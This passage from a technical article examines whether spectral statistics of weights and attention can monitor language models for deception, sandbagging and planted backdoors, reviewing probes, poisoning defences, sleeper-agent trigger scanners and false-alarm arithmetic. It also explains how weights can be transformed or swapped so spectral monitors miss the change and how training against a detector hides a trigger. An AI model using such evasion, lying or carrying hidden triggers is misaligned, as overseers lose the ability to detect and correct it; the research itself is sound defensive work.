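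MNIST is a very easy task, though. Plain logistic regression scores slightly above 90% on it, and ordinary training of the same network reached 96.8%. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed singular values, so being free to change the spectrum may well help a network even if α summarizes that change badly. Nobody has shown that a large language model would do equally well with every α fixed at 20.

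They also varied the spectrum at the start of training and then trained normally. Networks that started with an average α above 6 learned the task, and their α drifted down towards the usual range. Those that started between 1 and 3 failed to learn it, and their α stayed in that range. The final α depended partly on the initial α, which suggests that many good models have similar α values because their developers use similar initial weights. But the failures show that the spectrum does matter. The networks that failed started with a few singular values much larger than the rest, so most differences between inputs would have faded within a few layers.

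### An exact symmetry of attention

Transformers have a symmetry that changes α without changing the function at all. Suppose a head computes the query of a token with hidden state x as xW_Q, and the key of a token with hidden state y as yW_K, treating hidden states as rows. The score between them is xW_Q W_Kᵀyᵀ. Now multiply W_Q on the right by any invertible matrix B, and W_K by the transpose of B's inverse. The score becomes

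xW_Q B B⁻¹ W_Kᵀyᵀ = xW_Q W_Kᵀyᵀ.

Every score is the same as before, and so is every attention weight, on every text. (If the model adds bias vectors to its queries and keys, they need the same multiplication.)

For a case with two dimensions, let W_Q and W_K both be the identity matrix, and let B have 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1):

| | Original | Transformed |
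|---|---|---|
| **Query** | (1, 2) | (10, 0.2) |
| **Key** | (3, 1) | (0.3, 10) |
| **Score** | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| **Eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_Q** | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 |
| **Eigenvalues of W_KᵀW_K** | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 100 |

Two eigenvalues are too few to form a tail, but they show how the transformation changes α. If both are counted as the tail, the logarithms in the formula sum to 0 for the original, so α is infinite. For the transformed matrices they sum to 9.21, so α is 1.22.

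With a larger head, someone could give the query matrix any spectrum of positive singular values. If W_Q = UΣVᵀ has no zero singular values, multiplying it on the right by B = VΣ⁻¹S gives US, whose singular values are the positive diagonal entries of S. A compensating change to the key matrix keeps the attention scores the same. A developer could thus move a head's query matrix from an α of 20 to an α of 3 without any training, and no test of the model's behaviour would detect it.

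GPT-2 has this full freedom because it adds position information to the hidden states before it computes queries and keys. Many newer models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens, and B must not disturb these rotations.

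The B in the example does disturb them. If the distance between the tokens rotates the query by 90 degrees, the original query (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1), and its score with the key (3, 1) is −5. The transformed query (10, 0.2) becomes (−0.2, 10), and its score with the transformed key (0.3, 10) is 99.94.

Rotary encoding permits only matrices B that give the same result whether applied before or after the rotation. Because the pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, B can't mix them. Within a pair, it can rotate both coordinates by a fixed angle and multiply them by a common factor, as long as the key is divided by that factor. With a single pair, this doesn't change α, since both eigenvalues change in proportion. With several pairs, each can have its own factor. If a head has four dimensions and all its eigenvalues are 1, multiplying one pair by 10 and the other by 0.1 changes the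 eigenvalues to 100, 100, 0.01 and 0.01. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 such factors, so α can still change a lot, though some matrices can't be given every value of α.

Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise the length of each query and key, which removes most of the remaining freedom. The value vectors have a similar symmetry that neither technique affects. A head multiplies the weighted sum of its value vectors by an output matrix, so multiplying the value weights by B and the output weights by B⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged.

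The symmetry proves that a model's function doesn't determine α, but α needn't be arbitrary in trained models, because training favours some of the equivalent versions over others. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the version in which W_Q and W_K have the same singular values. Two models trained with the same recipe may therefore have comparable alphas, and α could still correlate with quality among such models. Comparing models from developers with different recipes is much less reliable.

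Computing the spectrum of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ would avoid the problem, because B cancels. Elhage and colleagues similarly used a combined matrix to search for copying heads, but most of the published evidence for α concerns separate matrices.

### A good spectrum without a good model

Removing these symmetries would still leave out the directions, which determine what a layer does with its inputs. Among the untrained networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues generated, those with an average α between 2 and 6 classified digits no better than the others. If someone kept the singular values of every weight matrix in a trained language model but replaced U and V with random directions, every α would stay the same and the model would produce nonsense. Free energy has the same limitation. In an experiment with shuffled labels, Wilson and colleagues found that its absolute level didn't distinguish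 untrained from trained networks.

A much smaller change is more worrying for a monitor. The final layer of a Pythia model has a separate set of weights for each token it can produce. Swapping the weights for "yes" and "no" makes the model answer "no" wherever it would have answered "yes", and vice versa. The swap only reorders the matrix's rows, so its singular values don't change, and neither do α and the free energy.

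α is the same for every answer a model gives, so a monitor can't use it to check a particular answer. A developer can still use it to look for layers that training barely changed, and needs to compute it only once per model.

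## Deception and planted behaviour

A model that lies represents one thing as true and states another, so a detector of wrong answers may not detect lies. Most of the evidence for attention spectra concerns wrong answers. Binkowski and colleagues, for example, labelled answers only as correct or incorrect, so their results don't show whether attention spectra can detect deception. Attention spectra could reveal a lie only if lying changed how a model distributes its attention in a way that affected the eigenvalues or singular values. The case for using spectral methods is stronger for planted triggers, which are phrases that switch a model to behaviour an attacker trained into it, because that training changes the weights.

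### What a lie would have to change

Suppose a company's system prompt tells a customer-service model to deny that a product has a known fault. To obey, the model has to use attention to get information from that instruction. It may also have to track both what is true and what it has told the customer, so that later answers agree with the earlier lie. Both tasks could lead the model to attend to tokens it would ignore if it were answering honestly.

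How much a spectrum would change depends on where the attention to the instruction comes from. Suppose that in a 1,000-token text, 50 answer tokens each move 0.2 of their attention from the first token to an instruction token at position 100. No self-attention weight changes, so AttentionScore stays the same. The instruction token's sink score and LapEigvals eigenvalue each rise by 50 × 0.2 / 901, or about 0.011. The detector would register this rise only if the eigenvalue were among the largest in the head.

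An honest answer could cause the same change. For example, if the instruction said to reply in French, the answer tokens would also have to draw on it. At best, a monitor could infer from the eigenvalues that an answer relied heavily on some earlier token, but not that the token belonged to an instruction to lie.

There is also a good argument that many lies barely change attention. To complete "The capital of Australia is", a model needs information from "capital" and "Australia", whether it writes "Canberra" or "Sydney". If an earlier layer has already encoded the intention to lie in the hidden state, a multi-layer perceptron can select the false city without a change in attention. The value vectors can also carry different content while the attention weights stay the same. A fluent lie might therefore have nearly the same attention matrices as a fluent true statement, at least until the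 first false word appears.

The argument that deception leaves a spectral signal is strongest when the context contains text the model can attend to while lying, such as a secret instruction or an earlier lie. It is much weaker when training has instilled the lie, as with a model that denies a hidden goal it acquired during fine-tuning. A monitor could compare that model with an honest one that gives the same denial, but fine-tuning also changes attention for reasons unrelated to deception. A difference between the two spectra would therefore be weak evidence of deception unless it recurred across many such pairs.

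### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested whether attention spectra distinguish lies from honest statements. The closest in form is *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which compares a model answering honestly with the same model sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It builds a graph of attention heads, connecting those whose activations are statistically dependent. Its hypothesis is that sandbagging changes how the heads are organised. But a graph of heads doesn't describe which tokens attend to which, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether sandbagging changes the spectrum of an attention matrix.

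A direct test of whether spectral summaries can detect deception would have to control for wording. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) compares active and passive sentences in three model families and finds large, consistent differences in the Fiedler value in layers 2 to 5. If liars wrote "the file was deleted" where honest speakers wrote "I deleted the file", a spectral detector could score well by recognising the passive.

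*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with pairs of texts that differ only in the persona the system prompt assigns, one deceptive and one honest. A test of attention spectra could use the same pairs, but any change to the system prompt can alter attention, so the test should also include pairs of honest personas that differ in some other way, such as profession. It should also report how well length alone separates the groups.

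### Attention heads that matter for lying

Indirect evidence suggests that attention plays a part in lying. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. When prompted to lie, the model answered only 2% of true-false questions correctly. Copying attention outputs from an honest run into layers 19 to 23, at the last 25 token positions, raised this to 63%. Only 46 heads in those layers, or 0.9% of the model's heads, had any effect.

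*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched attention heads one at a time, separately for lying and for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the heads that mattered for one tended to matter for the other, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.93. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), the heads with the largest effect were concentrated in layers 13 to 15.

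These results give a researcher a good idea of where to look, but they don't show that lying changes attention weights. A head's output combines its attention weights with the value vectors, and patching the output replaces the effects of both. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its output is (0.6, 0.4). If the output is (0.4, 0.6) when the model lies, either the weights or the value vectors may have swapped. An attention spectrum could detect only a change in the weights.

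A better experiment would copy only the attention weights from the honest run into the lying run, keeping the lying run's value vectors, and then do the reverse. If copying the weights restored the truthful answer, a spectral detector would at least have something to measure. The detector should then keep the heads separate, because averaging over a whole layer would dilute a change in a few heads.

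### Probes for deception

The better-tested approach is to train a linear probe on hidden states. A probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results, so it measures how far the hidden state points in one direction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason.

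They also removed the direction a probe had found, trained another probe, and repeated this until no useful direction remained. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Deception therefore isn't confined to one direction in these models, but each probe still needs a specified direction to read.

Singular values can be the same for honest and deceptive answers even when a linear probe can tell them apart. Suppose a two-token answer has hidden states (3, 1) and (1, 1) when it is honest, and (3, −1) and (1, −1) when it is deceptive. A probe that reads the second coordinate gets 1 for every honest token and −1 for every deceptive one. But the lengths of the hidden states and the dot product between them are the same in both cases, so both matrices of hidden states have singular values 3.41 and 0.59.

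The leading singular vectors may not reveal deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which hidden states vary most. These directions separated truthful from deceptive responses on simple, curated statements but not on more complex datasets. The most plausible reason is that topic and wording account for more of the variation than honesty does. A linear probe could still predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False".

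Probes have serious problems of their own. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on relatively simple lies, such as fabrications, and tested them on four other kinds. They read the hidden states of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths, about a fifth and two thirds of the way through the model. For comparison, they trained separate probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These comparison probes read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive. The AUROCs were:

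| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, earlier layer | Transferred probe, later layer | Comparison probe, earlier and later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims about itself, such as being human** | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| **Denying that it knows the user's gender** | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| **Wrong choices on hazardous exam questions** | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| **Denying that it has hazardous knowledge** | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

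At 0.13, the probe usually gives honest answers a higher deception score than lies, and a monitor wouldn't know to reverse the scores without labelled examples of that kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. Their probe may instead have learned something that accompanied the lies in its training data. More complicated probes didn't solve the problem, and neither did sparse autoencoders, which re-express hidden states as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

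The high scores in the last column suggest that the hidden states contain information about each kind of lie, but it is hard to find a single direction that works for all of them. *Representations in Motion* shows that the direction separating true from false statements also rotates from layer to layer, even when a prompt gives the model only an incentive to lie and no instruction to do so.

### Poisoned training data

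Spectral methods for planted behaviour began with image classifiers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied attackers who add mislabelled pictures to a training set. For instance, an attacker may put one grey pixel on pictures of planes and label them as birds. The trained network then classifies ordinary pictures normally but usually labels a plane as a bird if the pixel is present. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pixel is its trigger.

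"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" describes a method for removing training pictures that have been poisoned with a backdoor trigger. The method collects the network's hidden representations of all the training pictures with a given label, subtracts their average, and finds the leading singular vector. It scores each picture by the square of its component along this vector, removes the highest-scoring pictures, and retrains the network. The poisoned pictures stand out because the network has learned to represent the trigger strongly.

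Adding poisoned plane pictures to the bird category also raised the largest singular value, from 1,194 to 1,613, and poisoning the cat category raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. Someone who knew the clean value might therefore notice the attack from the singular values alone, but would need the singular vector to find the poisoned pictures. A defender normally has only the possibly poisoned data, and a varied category could have a large singular value without being poisoned.

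With the vector, the method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In its worst result, it left 57 of 250 poisoned planes, but the retrained network classified only 2.0% of marked planes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The method's guarantee is weaker when poisoning is rare. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples and σ the largest standard deviation, in any direction, within the clean or the poisoned group. Tran and colleagues prove that the leading vector separates the groups if the distance between their means is at least σ√(6/ε). This threshold is about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and 24σ when 1% are. Poisoning 1% may be enough for an attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models that process computer code, reports attacks that always succeeded at that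 rate.

### Singular vectors of a fine-tuning change

People who download a fine-tuned language model rarely get its training data, but they often have the original model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use the singular vectors of the difference.

Each singular value σ of the difference comes with an input direction v and an output direction u. If a layer's input has a component c along v, fine-tuning adds σc along u to the output. Suppose fine-tuning made only one such change, with σ = 5, v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). It then adds (0, 5) to the output for the input (1, 0) and nothing to the output for (0, 1). If v were (0, 1), these two results would swap, but the singular values would still be 5 and 0.

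Like α, a list of the singular values is the same for every prompt, so it can't show which prompt contains a trigger. This method therefore needs the singular vectors. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 leading output directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's hidden state. They flag a conversation if a token's similarity falls outside the range recorded so far, then widen the range to include it.

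This rule limits false alarms without labelled examples. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. However, widening the range may let a later use of the same trigger go undetected.

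They tested nine combinations of trigger and training method on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. In eight, the method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger and at most 0.7% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of responses to prompts with the trigger, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations. Detection improved greatly when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

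A monitor that examines weights has an advantage over one that examines hidden states because it doesn't need to have seen the trigger. For one backdoored model, the leading directions of variation in the hidden states separated triggered prompts when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10. However, without subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, detection from weights was perfect on some models and nearly random on others.

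Knowing the tokens' directions can even reveal a backdoor's trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly a weight change acts on each vocabulary token, compared with the changes in several clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. A monitor could not have identified the trigger from singular values, because they measure only the size of a change along each direction.

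The comparison with clean models was essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The signal also doesn't identify the backdoor's mechanism, since restoring every weight the method examined left the attack working 97% of the time.

Any such signal may stop working if an attacker trains the model to suppress it. When Khilar added the detection statistic to the attacker's training objective as a penalty, the detection method recovered neither of two triggers, and both backdoors still worked every time.

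### When singular values might be enough

Deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all is easier, and singular values may sometimes be enough to do it. The best evidence concerns LoRA adapters, small add-ons that store the fine-tuning change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. In an adapter of rank 16, the change to each weight matrix has at most 16 non-zero singular values.

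A simple backdoor might put most of its change into one direction, so that the largest singular value makes up a large share of the total. That share is half when the singular values are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but a quarter when they are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes this share for each of a layer's four attention matrices, along with the largest singular value, the total size of the change and the entropy of the singular values. Its fifth statistic, kurtosis, measures how extreme the individual matrix entries are and doesn't depend on singular values alone.

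A classifier trained on these 20 numbers correctly sorted all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Singular values probably account for much of this accuracy, but kurtosis was the best single statistic on Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.800 for the largest value's share. Although the classifier made no errors on each model's 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The detector needed 500 labelled adapters for each model, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that attackers make no effort to evade it.

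*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) is less encouraging. Its clean and poisoned adapters learned the same task, so a difference in task can't explain the results. The following statistics all depend only on singular values:

| Statistic across an adapter's 196 matrices | AUROC, 1.5 billion parameters | AUROC, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Variation in the size of the change** | 1.000 | 0.645 |
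| **Average size of the change** | 0.983 | 0.684 |
| **Average entropy of the singular values** | 0.808 | 0.658 |
| **Average participation ratio** | 0.775 | 0.579 |

Other measures of concentration in a few directions scored only 0.52 to 0.64 on the smaller model. The poisoned adapters had larger changes spread over many matrices rather than a single dominant direction. On the larger model, the random seed used in training affected the size of the change more than the poisoning did. Both comparisons include only four clean adapters, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large enough to matter. Singular values can reveal some backdoors in small models, but the same threshold may not work on a larger one.

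### Attention around a trigger

Triggers can also change attention while the model runs. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) studies sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. When a trigger came before an ordinary prompt, its tokens attended to each other, but the prompt's tokens attended little to the trigger. In a plot of the attention matrix, the two form separate triangles. The pattern was clearest when the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, because the prompt then did not affect the output.

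A spectrum could reflect this pattern in principle. If each group of tokens attended only to itself, the symmetrised graph would fall into two parts and its Fiedler value would be 0. But a strong attention sink would hide most of the effect by keeping the two groups connected through the first token, as it would for an injected instruction. Two unrelated paragraphs could lower the Fiedler value in the same way.

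Bullwinkel and colleagues average the attention from the prompt's tokens to a candidate trigger's tokens, rather than using a spectrum. This requires knowing where the prompt and the trigger each begin and end. To find candidates, they give the model only the markers that precede a user's message and generate 510 continuations, since sleeper agents often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data. They collect recurring strings, rank them by attention and by their effect on the output, and test whether the top ten change the model's behaviour.

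This scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The scanner depends on the model reproducing its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) generated 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor.

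Other backdoors affect attention differently. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention concentrates on the trigger in backdoored versions of BERT, an older model in which each token can attend to tokens before and after it. This happens only when the trigger is present, so a monitor that examines only ordinary inputs would miss it. The concentration might appear in a spectrum as an attention sink, but a monitor couldn't tell it from a harmless sink without the token's position.

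A trigger may not produce unusual attention. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch languages. Some of the heads that respond to the trigger also represent the output language in normal use. The attention spectrum after such a trigger might therefore look like that of an ordinary request in French.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the backdoor depended mainly on the multi-layer perceptrons, which attention matrices don't describe. Replacing the output of one perceptron matrix in layers 18 to 21 with the clean model's output cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for the value vectors never brought the rate below 47%. The experiment didn't replace queries or keys, so it doesn't rule out a change in attention weights.

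Detectors that use hidden states can do very well on planted triggers, but their performance depends on the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), linear probes have achieved an AUROC above 0.99 at recognising when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even when the probes' training examples didn't contain the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested two detectors that look for unusual hidden states. Both scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger but close to chance on one that depended on the user's biography.

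### When deception is rare

Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose a detector's scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, and its AUROC is 0.85, which is higher than most of the spectral results for factual errors. The mean deceptive score is then 1.47 standard deviations above the mean honest score. To flag only 1% of honest answers, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean, or 0.86 above the deceptive mean. At that threshold, the detector catches only 19.5% of deceptive answers.

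If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The detector catches about 19 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 500 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 835 hours to check them all.

The table gives the same calculation for better detectors and a stricter threshold:

| AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false alarms | Real alarms | Lies caught at 0.1% false alarms | Real alarms |
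|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.85** | 19% | 1 in 515 | 5% | 1 in 193 |
| **0.95** | 50% | 1 in 201 | 22% | 1 in 46 |
| **0.99** | 83% | 1 in 121 | 58% | 1 in 18 |

If one response in 10,000 were a lie, a detector that caught every lie with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have about one real alarm in 101. A detector that caught half the lies would need a false-alarm rate of 0.005% for half its alarms to be real, which requires an AUROC of about 0.997. *Watch the Weights* has the same problem. In one of its successful tests, the method caught every triggered response and flagged 0.36% of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contained the trigger, about one alarm in 37 would be real.

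A spectral detector that needs little compute could flag suspicious answers for a more compute-intensive check, but it would have to flag most of the lies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 that flags 90% of the lies also flags 43% of the honest answers.

A monitor is more likely to be right when it judges a whole model instead of a single answer. If a model lies in ten conversations and the detector's errors are independent, averaging the ten scores raises the AUROC from 0.85 to over 0.999. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a habit of phrasing that causes one error will probably cause others.
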